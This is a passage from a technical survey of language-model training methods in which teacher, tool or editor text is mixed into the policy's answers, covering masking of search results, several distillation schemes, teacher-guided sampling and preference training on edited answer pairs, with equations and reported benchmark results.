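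The omitted work of generating teacher answers can be substantial when no dataset exists. *Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyse cyber threats, used LUFFY as a baseline and first had to generate teacher answers for it. The teacher made 1,017,847 attempts to produce one acceptable answer for each of 32,000 prompts, or about 32 attempts per prompt. The paper's own method needed at most 24 attempts per prompt throughout reinforcement learning, all written by the policy itself.

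A fairer comparison would run PrefixRL, LUFFY, Prefix-RFT and a correctly implemented two-stage baseline with the same policy, problems, teacher's answers and total computation. It would report results on easy and hard problems separately, because the present evidence suggests the ranking may change between them. So far, selective training on the teacher's tokens has worked better when the policy lacks a general skill the teacher has, while masked openings have worked better when the policy already reasons well but never solves certain problems.

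### Text retrieved by a tool

Search results are also foreign tokens, but the policy will never have to write them. Several experiments suggest that training on them does harm.

*Search-R1* (2025) trains models to query a search engine while they reason. With Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, masking the retrieved text made training more stable and results consistently better. *ZeroSearch* (2025) repeated the comparison with a simulated search engine and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The average score over seven question-answering tests was 36.1 with the mask and 34.5 without it. Five of the seven scores were higher with the mask, and the other two were identical. Removing the mask also lowered the training reward substantially.

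These effects are smaller than the collapse Tool-Star reported for training with several tools, but they are in the same direction. The squeezing effect may be one cause, because retrieved pages contain many words that the policy would rarely have predicted, and without a mask, training lowers the probability of those words after each failed attempt.

The policy can still learn to read documents when their tokens are masked. *R-Search* (2025) masks what the search engine returns but trains on the evidence the policy then writes out from those results. Because the policy chose those words, training can properly credit them for the outcome, which makes good extracts more likely.

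However, authorship can't be the only reason masking helps. In *SSRL* (2025), the model has no search engine and writes its own search results from memory. The usual update is correct for these tokens because the model wrote them, yet masking them still improved performance. This may be because all the tokens share one advantage, so a correct final answer strengthens every recalled fact, including irrelevant or false ones, and a wrong answer weakens true ones. Masking the recalled text limits the update to the queries and the reasoning. Masking could help Search-R1 partly for the same reason, since its retrieved passages also mix relevant and irrelevant facts.

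## Distillation in which teacher and student alternate within one text

The methods described so far train on the tokens that appear in a text. Distillation can instead train the policy (the student) to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token at every position, regardless of which model wrote that token. The choice of author still matters because each written token becomes part of the context for later positions, which determines the contexts the student is trained on.

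In the running example, suppose the student opens with B. The loss at the first position still compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, so it pushes the student towards A. At later positions, the loss trains the student to continue after B as the teacher would. If the teacher had written A, the target at the first position would have been the same, but the student would have been trained to continue from A.

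The strength of the push depends on how the loss measures the difference between the teacher's distribution $q$ and the student's distribution $\pi$. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, is large when the student gives little probability to tokens that the teacher favours. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$, is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. A small training step changes the logit of token $v$ in proportion to

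$$q(v)-\pi(v)\quad\text{(forward)},\qquad \pi(v)\left[\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)\right]\quad\text{(reverse)}$$

Reverse KL is infinite if the teacher never opens with B, so this example assumes the teacher chooses B 1 percent of the time. With forward KL, the push on A is then 0.989, the same as the average push from imitating sampled teacher openings. With reverse KL it is only 0.0115, because the push is multiplied by the student's probability of choosing A, which is 0.001.

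Full distributions for a single answer of 16,000 tokens take up 4.8 gigabytes of memory, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) reports that developers often compare the models only on sampled or top-ranked tokens, which they typically choose from the student's distribution. If the loss uses only the token that the student sampled, the average push on A is still 0.0115, but 60 percent of it comes from the one attempt in a thousand that opens with A. In every other attempt, the update only lowers the probability of B, which raises the probabilities of the remaining openings in proportion to their current values, so an untried opening C with a probability of 0.009 would gain nine times as much as A. The teacher can therefore guide the student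 to a move the student never samples only if the loss covers tokens outside the student's sample.

### Speculative knowledge distillation

Speculative knowledge distillation replaces any student token outside the teacher's 25 most probable. The student proposes five tokens at a time, the teacher checks them in one pass, and the student continues from the first replacement. Xu and colleagues took the idea from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text to speed up a large one. The usual acceptance rule in speculative decoding reproduces the large model's distribution exactly, so using it here would have made every training text a sample from the teacher. The top-25 rule is looser and keeps much more of the student's writing.

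Training starts fairly close to imitation of the teacher and moves towards the student's own text without a schedule. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to translate Assamese into English, the teacher replaced 40.9 percent of tokens at the start, 9.7 percent after 150 updates and 5.4 percent after 1,225. For a student that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, the teacher replaced only 4.7 percent at the start.

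The table compares methods for training the 2-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and about 1,000 prompts per task. The translation and summary columns give automatic quality scores, and the last column gives accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Who wrote the training text | Translation | Summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers, imitated token by token | 72.5 | 31.7 | 18.7 |
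| Reference answers, with the teacher's distribution as target | 73.3 | 34.1 | 22.5 |
| The student | 36.1 | 34.1 | 25.3 |
| References or the student, chosen at random for each answer | 74.8 | 34.9 | 26.2 |
| Student and teacher within one answer | 75.3 | 35.0 | 29.1 |

Training on the student's own text worked badly for translation. In one early sample, a smaller student repeated the words "in the past" until the answer ended, and a teacher can teach little about how to continue such a text. After supervised fine-tuning had given the 2-billion-parameter student a better start, on-policy distillation scored 74.6 in translation and 28.8 in mathematics, close to speculative distillation's 75.0 and 29.2. Most of speculative distillation's advantage therefore came from getting a weak student through early training.

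Xu and colleagues also measured both models' perplexity on each kind of text. Perplexity is higher for text to which a model assigns lower probability. For both models, the spliced translations fell between the other two kinds. The teacher's perplexity was 46.8 on the student's translations, 10.8 on the spliced ones and 1.57 on the references. The student's was 44 on its own translations, 358 on the spliced ones and 5,606 on the references.

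The lower the acceptance threshold, the more of the student's tokens the teacher replaces. Any threshold between 5 and 50 beat both distillation on reference answers and distillation on the student's own text in all three tasks, while very low and very high values did worse. Xu and colleagues also tried lowering the threshold during training, but this did no better than keeping it constant. They suggest that lowering it makes the teacher replace tokens when the student no longer needs it to. Switching from reference answers to the student's own text halfway through training did worse than splicing, and often worse than using either kind of text throughout.

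The rule depends on a token's rank in the teacher's distribution, so it can keep a token to which the teacher gives very low probability. In the running example, B has a probability of only 1 percent under the teacher but is its second choice. The teacher would leave B in place, and nearly all early training text would continue from the wrong opening. The student would still learn to open with A, because Xu and colleagues use forward KL over the whole distribution, but it would start sampling A only later. In their experiments the student sampled only from its most likely tokens, those that together made up half of its probability, so it could not have written a token as rare as A until the loss had made that token common.

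### Sampling from a mixture of the two models

Instead of replacing rejected tokens, a program can draw every token from a weighted average of the two models' distributions:

$$m(v)=(1-\gamma)\,\pi(v)+\gamma\,q(v)$$

MiniLLM (Gu et al., 2023) samples its training text in this way and minimises reverse KL. The exact correction is again a product of likelihood ratios, here $\pi/m$. Each ratio is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, about 1.11 when $\gamma=0.1$, but the product over a long text can still shrink towards zero. MiniLLM instead uses only the current token's ratio as the weight.

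The shortened weight also gives the student useful practice at continuing from A. With $\gamma=0.1$, the mixture opens with A in about one attempt in ten instead of one in a thousand. The ratio for A is about 0.01, which brings the average push on the opening back to the 0.0115 of on-policy training. That ratio isn't applied to the tokens after A, so the student learns from them at nearly full strength. As with a masked opening, the student practises from a start it would rarely produce alone, but here it also receives the teacher's target for the opening.

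Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpolated Policy Distillation*, use the same mixture, normally with $\gamma=0.1$, and found a faster way to sample from it. The student drafts a block of tokens and the teacher accepts each with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;1-\gamma+\gamma\,\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)}\right\}$$

At the first rejection, the program draws a replacement from the tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. The rejection rate is $\gamma$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Changing $\gamma$ affects how often the teacher replaces a token but not the distribution from which the replacement is drawn.

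Even a small $\gamma$ can change a text greatly. If the distance averages 0.2, the teacher replaces about 2 percent of tokens, or 20 in a text of 1,000, and each replacement changes the context for everything after it. In the running example, 57 percent of groups of eight attempts would include at least one that opens with A, compared with 0.8 percent when the student writes alone.

Shi and colleagues apply the usual on-policy distillation loss to accepted tokens and plain imitation to replacements, because the replacements' large log-ratios could make the distillation loss unstable. Both text-only and multimodal students did better with this method than with imitation alone, on-policy distillation alone, or imitation followed by on-policy distillation.

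To find the source of the gain, Shi and colleagues trained a student of 0.6 billion parameters on text from the mixture, with the ordinary distillation loss on every token. This gave most of the improvement on school mathematics problems, and they attribute it to the mixture alone. But the mixture also changed how strongly tokens are pushed, because their loss acts only on the sampled token and doesn't correct for the mixture. A would receive a direct push in one attempt in ten, and by the earlier calculation its average push rises from 0.0115 to about 0.69. A run with MiniLLM's one-token weight would separate this effect from that of the new contexts, because it would keep the contexts and remove the extra push.

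### A teacher's paragraph inside the student's answer

In *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*, Chen, Yao and Kong (2026) held the text fixed and varied only the loss. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student wrote the first paragraph of a mathematics answer, a 4-billion-parameter teacher wrote the second, and the student wrote the rest. The student then trained on these answers for four updates.

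| Loss on the teacher's paragraph | Accuracy without the teacher |
|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9% |
| None | 49.5% |
| Forward KL | 50.0% |
| Reverse KL | 49.9% |

The three treatments were equivalent within the 5-point margin that Chen and colleagues had set beforehand. This was because including the teacher's paragraph hardly changed the direction of the update. The paragraph made up 2.7 percent of the tokens, and its gradient was about 8 percent as large as the gradient from the student's tokens.

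The paragraph didn't help as context either. In a second test on 512 questions, students trained on spliced answers scored 0.9 points higher than students trained on answers they had written alone, with a 95 percent interval from −1.5 to 3.2. Chen and colleagues also moved the teacher's text to the point where failed answers went wrong, which gave it a larger share of the gradient. In a pilot, training on those tokens appeared to help, but a planned replication didn't confirm this, even with four times the weight on the teacher's tokens.

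These runs were too short to rule out slower effects. Longer training wasn't possible because, after eight updates, about 184 of 512 answers hit the length limit, which erased most of the gain. Random changes to the parameters, of the same size as the trained ones, raised accuracy by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The tests also used a low-precision number format that rounds away most small changes to the parameters. At full precision, the models from the replication often failed to stop writing. Since the student always wrote the first paragraph, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a teacher's text can introduce an opening the student would never write.

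### When the teacher has to continue the student's text

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher gives good guidance whatever the student has written so far. *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting off students' mathematics answers partway and having the teacher finish them. The table gives the teacher's accuracy, averaged over five competitions, before and after extra training on such partial answers.

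| Share of the student's answer kept | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, adapted | DeepSeek 7B, original | DeepSeek 7B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0 | 54.4 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| 25% | 32.8 | 50.5 | 40.3 | 44.8 |
| 50% | 28.9 | 49.9 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| 90% | 22.4 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

A student that continues its own partial answers succeeds, on average, as often as when it starts from scratch, which was 12.5 percent of the time for the student paired with Qwen3-4B. The teacher's lead over this student so fell from 48.5 percentage points when both started from scratch to 9.9 points when both continued from near the end of the student's answers.

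The teacher's extra training resembles reinforcement learning from masked openings, except that the teacher continues text the student began. A program cuts each student answer at a random point between 1 and 90 percent of its length. The teacher writes eight continuations and earns a reward for each correct final answer, and a mask keeps the student's tokens out of the update. The student then learns from the adapted teacher through ordinary on-policy distillation.

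With the adapted Qwen3-4B teacher, the student's accuracy rose from 31.5 to 35.3 percent. When the teacher instead had the same amount of reinforcement learning on bare problems, its student reached only 32.0 percent. The adapted teacher was worse than the original at solving problems from scratch but taught better. For the DeepSeek pair, the student scored 29.6 percent before distillation, 30.2 with the original teacher, 32.4 with the teacher trained on bare problems and 33.2 with the adapted one. A third pair gained 0.8 points from adaptation. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

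Part of the teacher's decline probably comes from errors in the openings rather than their unfamiliar style. Openings of equal length and quality from another model would help separate these causes, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues didn't test any. The teacher's success at finishing an answer is also only indirect evidence that its probabilities at each token are a good training signal.

The distillation loss acts only on tokens that the student sampled. A better teacher can therefore judge the student's moves more accurately, but it doesn't add new ones to the text. In the running example, the adapted teacher would give better guidance after B, but A would still appear only if the student tried it. The reported scores are averages over 16 attempts, so they can rise either because the student finds new approaches or because it uses good ones more often.

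### Training only the first part of the answer

Ending the student's answer early can also avoid poor teacher feedback on later tokens. Zhang, Yang and colleagues let the student write only the first part of each answer and apply the distillation loss to that part, mainly to save computation. They had found that in full on-policy distillation, the student and teacher disagreed most in the early tokens.

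One experiment compared different parts of the answer directly, using Qwen3-8B as the teacher and its base version as the student. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition after 30 updates. Before these updates, the student scored 5.2 percent.

| Tokens with a loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 40.0% |
| First 1,024 | 34.8% |
| Second 1,024 | 16.0% |
| Third 1,024 | 15.8% |
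| Fourth 1,024 | 22.5% |
| Last 1,024 | 23.8% |

One problem in the competition gives three equations containing logarithms. The untrained student miscopied the fractions and so got the wrong answer, but it solved the problem when given the first 128 tokens of the teacher's solution. After distillation on openings alone, it began by replacing the logarithms with three new variables and reached the right answer without help. The teacher wrote none of the training text, so the student learned to write better openings by having its own judged. The untrained student may have used the same approach in other attempts, so the example doesn't show that the approach was new to it.

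Training on the first 2,048 tokens reached 39.2 percent accuracy with about a tenth of the computation of full distillation, which reached 44.2 percent. A schedule that lengthened the trained part by 256 tokens at each update reached 44.0 percent and cut the training time from 148 hours to 53. The researchers used this competition to choose which version of each model to report, so all of these scores may be slightly high.

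After training on the first 1,024 tokens, a smaller student with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 0.2 to 8.1 percent on the same competition, but fell from 11.2 to 1.1 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 9.1 to 1.9 percent on a general knowledge test. Its disagreement with the teacher also grew in the later, untrained part of its answers. This resembles the case of a policy that can begin an elegant proof but not finish it. With the lengthening schedule, the science and general knowledge scores were 23.6 and 39.4 percent, close to those from full distillation.

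Who wrote the short openings also mattered. With the loss on the first 256 tokens, the small student improved under both forward and reverse KL when it wrote those tokens itself. When the openings came from another model's solutions, reverse KL gave only mild gains, and forward KL often left the student worse than before training. Forward KL most strongly reinforces a rare opening, but this helps little if the student never learns how to continue from it.

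### Steering by a teacher that has seen the solution

*When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICO, a reinforcement learning method in which the teacher's only role is to choose which tokens the student may sample. When all eight of the student's attempts at a problem fail, the student writes one more with help from the teacher, which has a correct solution in its prompt that the student never sees.

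At each position, the program goes through the teacher's 20 most probable tokens, starting with the most probable, and keeps those that are also among the student's top 50. It stops once the kept tokens hold at least 80 percent of the student's probability, and the student samples among them in proportion to its own probabilities. If the 20 tokens don't reach 80 percent, the student samples as usual. A guided attempt that reaches the correct answer replaces one of the eight failures.

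The 80 percent rule limits how far the teacher can steer. If $Z$ is the share of the student's probability that the candidates hold, rescaling multiplies each candidate's probability by $1/Z$, which is at most 1.25. The KL divergence from the student's distribution at that position is

$$-\log Z\le-\log 0.8\approx0.22$$

In the running example, any set of candidates that holds 80 percent of the probability must include B, so A's chance could rise from 0.001 to at most 0.00125. The teacher would almost never get the student to open with A.

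The result is different when the same rarity comes from many small choices. If a solution requires 31 choices in a row and the student makes each one correctly 80 percent of the time, the student succeeds with probability $0.8^{31}\approx0.001$. A teacher that removes the wrong 20 percent at every step makes success certain without breaking the rule. PICO can therefore supply a sequence the student would rarely complete, provided every token in it is already fairly likely for the student.

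Many hard problems seem to be of this kind. Guided attempts solved about 80 percent of the mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter student had failed in all eight attempts, and about 76 percent for an 8-billion-parameter student. On simulated household tasks the figure was 36 percent. The checker tests only the final answer, so some of these solutions may contain faulty reasoning. During training, the candidates accounted for an average of 91 to 94 percent of the student's probability.

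The update multiplies each guided token's likelihood ratio by $Z$. This corrects for the rescaling at that position but not for the guided text before it, much like MiniLLM's shortened weight. Leaving out the factor lowered the 4-billion-parameter student's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 37.2 to 35.3. The average was 33.8 when the teacher wrote the extra attempt by itself and 32.7 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The student gained more from correct answers in words it was likely to use than from the teacher's text.

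Across six mathematics and science benchmarks, PICO averaged 32.0 with the smaller student and 35.4 with the larger one. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 27.9 and 31.8, LUFFY 29.8 and 33.6, and Prefix-RFT 25.5 and 31.5, although Huang and colleagues had found Prefix-RFT better than both LUFFY and ordinary reinforcement learning. Guided sampling raised the time per update from 28 to 44 minutes.

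Pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, is a better guide to whether a student has acquired new solutions. On three competitions with 93 problems in total, the smaller student solved eight more problems by this measure after PICO than after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the larger student solved ten more. But the larger student solved as many problems after RLRT as after PICO. RLRT is another baseline, which gives extra weight to tokens the student prefers in its successful answers.

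## Preference training on edited and partly rewritten answers

When an editor corrects a model's draft, developers can use the draft and the corrected version as a preference pair, with the corrected version marked as better. The two versions usually share most of their words, so what the policy learns depends on how the loss treats shared text and on whether the edit comes at the start of the answer or later.

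### Where the edit falls

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the DPO loss given earlier, which equals $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The margin $\Delta$ measures how far training has moved the policy towards the better answer $y_w$ and away from the worse one $y_l$. Token by token, it is

$$\Delta=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}-\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}$$

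When both answers share an opening, each token in it has the same context in both, so it adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out of $\Delta$. The opening therefore gets no direct credit, whoever wrote it. In the running example, if a teacher writes A and the policy then writes one good continuation and one bad one, the pair directly trains only the continuations. The policy can learn to choose A only through shared parameters, as with a masked opening.

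*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) takes its pairs from trees of reasoning steps and masks the tokens that both answers share at the start. The mask matters in variants of the loss that divide each answer's log-probability by its length, because the shared tokens then have a different weight in each answer. It has no effect on the plain loss, where the shared tokens' terms already cancel.

An edit in the middle works differently. Say the policy wrote "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies in the south-east", and an editor changed Sydney to Canberra. Write $s$ for the text before the edit, $a$ for the replacement, $b$ for the deleted phrase and $r$ for the unchanged rest. Apart from constants, the rest contributes

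$$\sum_t\big[\log\pi_\theta(r_t\mid x,s,a,r_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(r_t\mid x,s,b,r_{<t})\big]$$

The words are identical but their contexts differ, so the terms don't cancel. Training makes "which lies in the south-east" more likely after Canberra and less likely after Sydney, even though both cities are in the south-east.

In a network, the two contexts use much the same parameters. To see the consequence, imagine that they share a single logit for an unchanged word, which has probability $p_a$ after the replacement and $p_b$ after the deleted phrase. The net push on that logit is proportional to

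$$(1-p_a)-(1-p_b)=p_b-p_a$$

A policy usually assigns higher probability to the unchanged words that follow an edit when they come after its own phrase than when they come after the editor's. If one of those words has probability $p_b=0.9$ after the policy's phrase and $p_a=0.6$ after the editor's, the push on it is +0.3. Some developers instead start from a correct answer and insert a mistake to make the worse version. The unchanged words are then usually more probable after the correct text, so the push is negative. Repairing a bad answer and damaging a good one can therefore produce similar-looking pairs with opposite effects on the unchanged words.

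If the editor changes the opening from B to A, the pair can teach the policy to start with A. The DPO loss raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, and doesn't directly change the logits of other openings. With $\beta=0.1$, the coefficient on this update starts at 0.05 however rare A is. For a token as rare as A, this is between the coefficients for LUFFY's shaped ratio and plain imitation. If the answers differ nowhere else, the DPO coefficient is still 0.033 when A reaches 50 percent. If they also differ later, training can widen the margin through those later tokens, which makes the update to A's logit smaller.

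### Why the better answer can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall while both lose probability, as long as the worse one loses more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred answers become less likely on average as the loss falls.

Training a model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely. In experiments with single-token answers, each model was trained on one prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included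 "No" and "Never".

This can happen because all the tokens' logits depend on the same hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. If each logit could be adjusted separately, training would raise the preferred token's logit and lower the other's. Each logit is the inner product of the hidden state and a vector for the token, so training on the pair moves the hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. When the tokens have similar meanings, most of the shared meaning cancels out of that difference.

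The table gives an invented example with two-dimensional vectors. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(0,-1)$, and the hidden state moves four units in that direction.

| Token | Vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Never | (1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Yes | (−1, −0.5) | 0.14 | 0.55 |

"No" is now thousands of times as likely as "Never", so the loss has improved, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

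For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden states $h$ at all positions. With $S_w=\sum_k h_{w,k}$ for the better answer and $S_l=\sum_k h_{l,k}$ for the worse one, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2$$

They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs, with scores that differed from set to set. The preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores.

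Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement in the tests by Razin and colleagues. This seems to conflict with *Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024), which attributes displacement to small edit distances, and with the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the problem as worst when the two answers barely differ. The disagreement may come from the data, since Razin and colleagues used general preference datasets, in which one-phrase edits are probably rare. The calculation with $p_b-p_a$ supports the concern about small edits, at least for correct answers with an inserted mistake.

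Displacement can also occur when the model writes both answers itself. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as better. For more than 70 percent of prompts, both answers were refusals, so training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent because the paired answers were so similar.

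*InfoPO* (2025) argues that the gradient becomes extremely large as the worse answer's probability nears zero, because the gradient divides by that probability. But the derivative of the probability shrinks at the same rate, so the direct push on any one token's logit never exceeds its coefficient. Unlikely tokens still get stronger pushes than likely ones, and training makes the rejected tokens less likely.

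### Remedies

Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses a simpler safeguard, a supervised loss on the preferred answer with a weight of 0.2. That loss also trains the policy on an opening shared by both answers, which the preference loss ignores. If both answers open with the teacher's A, the supervised loss trains the policy to write A.

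In the refusal experiment, a supervised term prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. The filter kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. It might discard most of the data in a collection of small edits. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that very similar pairs may still contain useful local information, even if a margin-based loss can't use it safely.

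Other methods treat individual tokens differently. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply. *GAW-PO* (2026) weakens the penalty on a rejected token when it estimates that the penalty would interfere with preferred behaviour. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests removing about 50 common token types from the score while leaving them in the context. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the influence of the whole rejected answer.

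*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of preference training on nearly identical pairs. Its models extract labelled records from messages between patients and clinicians. The better answer is the correct set of records, and the worse one usually contains a single plausible error, such as a label the model often confuses with the right one. Averaged over six models, DPO lowered the score for the main labels by 0.6 points compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, and DPO-Positive by 0.3. The paper's own method raised it by 4.5 points by adding a supervised loss on preferred tokens whose probability is below 0.87.

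That gain may partly reflect other differences between the runs. When Fodeh and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.25, so that the extra loss applied to far fewer tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.6. The same model scored 74.8 with plain DPO, which has no such loss.

### Answers revised by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared pairs made by revising answers with pairs that the policy wrote by itself, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. In their method, contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a prompt and GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model, improves the answer while changing as little as possible. The original answer is used as the worse one in the pair and the revision as the better one.

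On average, the two answers in a CLAIR pair shared 43 percent of their distinct tokens, only slightly more than the 39 percent shared by two answers that the policy wrote independently. In one revision, GPT-4-turbo corrected a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three, but it also reworded several sentences and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

For comparison, GPT-4-turbo wrote the better answer from scratch instead of revising an existing one. All datasets used the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. Each figure is an average over 18 checkpoints of one training run.

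| Author of the better answer | DPO | APO-zero | Imitation of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 0.6 / 2.7 | 0.0 / 2.2 | −0.9 / 2.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo, revising the policy's draft | −1.7 / 2.8 | 2.9 / 4.4 | −0.9 / 0.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo, from scratch | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 | 0.5 / 2.7 |

APO-zero, a loss from the same paper, raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one through separate terms. It minimises $-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)$, where $r=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is computed for the better answer ($w$) and the worse one ($l$). If the two answers share an opening, its gradients from the two terms cancel at the start of training, when both values of $r$ are zero. Later the opening can receive a net gradient, because each term's gradient shrinks as its $r$ moves away from zero.

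With plain DPO, revised pairs were no better than pairs the policy wrote alone. They did better with APO-zero and with KTO-pair, another loss that scores the two answers separately. With KTO-pair, revised pairs changed the score by an average of 0.8 points on the June version of the benchmark and 2.9 on the August version, against −0.5 and 1.1 for policy-written pairs. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points came from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen on the benchmark itself, while the average gain on the August version was 2.9. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, policy-written pairs gave the best result, a gain of 7.6 points against 5.1 for revised pairs.

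When GPT-4-turbo wrote the better answer from scratch instead of editing the weaker one, the two answers differed in many irrelevant ways. Imitating the better answers still helped the model a little, but contrastive training on the pairs made it worse, so a better author was not enough to make a pair useful.

### Answers corrected by people

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked people to correct false details in a model's descriptions of images. They collected about 1,400 corrected answers, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Their loss replaces each answer's log-probability with a weighted average,

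$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in U}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+5\sum_{t\in C}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],\qquad N=|U|+5|C|$$

where $U$ contains the unchanged tokens and $C$ the corrected ones, or the text they replaced in the worse answer. Because $N$ can differ between the two answers, a shared opening no longer cancels exactly. With 50 unchanged tokens, and a correction of 6 tokens in place of 10, its tokens have weight $1/80$ in the better answer and $1/100$ in the worse one. The difference gives the opening a small push upwards. A correction longer than the original would push it down.

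On 146 test questions, 74.7 percent of the original model's answers contained an invented detail. Fine-tuning on an existing dataset of questions about images reduced this to 65.1 percent. Adding the corrections through plain DPO reduced it to 57.5 percent, and the extra weight reduced it to 55.5 percent. The corrections therefore helped, but the extra weight accounts for only about three of the 146 answers.

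Yu and colleagues also found that 200 corrected answers reduced invented details about as much as roughly ten times as many rankings. They attribute this to the precision of a correction. Two ranked answers can differ in truthfulness, in superficial habits that happen to go with better answers, and in random wording, and the ranking doesn't show which difference matters. A correction removes most of the differences in habits and wording. However, the rankings came from another project, so the two sets of answers also had different sources.

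When training Llama 3, Meta ranked human-edited answers above the originals, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't report how much this helped. The developers discarded pairs with similar answers and kept only those in which the annotator judged one answer clearly better. CLAIR instead looks for small contrasts between answers. This difference supports the observation in *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) that researchers disagree about how different the two answers should be.

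Meta's developers also masked formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, in both versions. Leaving these tokens in the loss sometimes made the model repeat itself at the end or stop abruptly. The developers suggest this happens because the loss both raises and lowers the probability of the same token. By the earlier argument, these effects would cancel exactly for a marker at the start of both answers, but not for the marker at the end, because it follows different text in each.

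### Users' edits to drafts

People who use writing and coding assistants edit drafts for their own purposes, so companies can collect corrections without paying annotators. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that each edit provides three kinds of training signal. The final text is a target for imitation, the two versions form a preference pair, and the amount of editing measures how unsatisfactory the draft was. By contrast, a ranking of two answers gives only their order, without showing where the worse one is wrong or what should replace the faulty part, and the better one may still be poor.

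An edit is weaker evidence about the words the user left alone than about the words they changed, because the user may have approved of the unchanged words or may not have bothered to fix them. To study this, Misra and colleagues simulated users with a language model that had hidden style preferences, such as brevity or a question-and-answer format. A strong user edited each answer to fit every preference, while a weak user edited each answer to fit only some of them. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. The table shows how much a strong user had to edit the policy's answers after training, relative to their length.

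| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitating a weak user's edits hardly improved the summaries, because the edited text still contained most of the faults. The theory predicts this. If a user turns any draft into the ideal answer with probability at least $\gamma$, perfect imitation reduces the distance between the policy and the ideal policy by at least a fraction $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.1$, up to 90 percent of the distance may remain however many edits the policy is trained on, unless the developer collects new edits to the improved policy's drafts.

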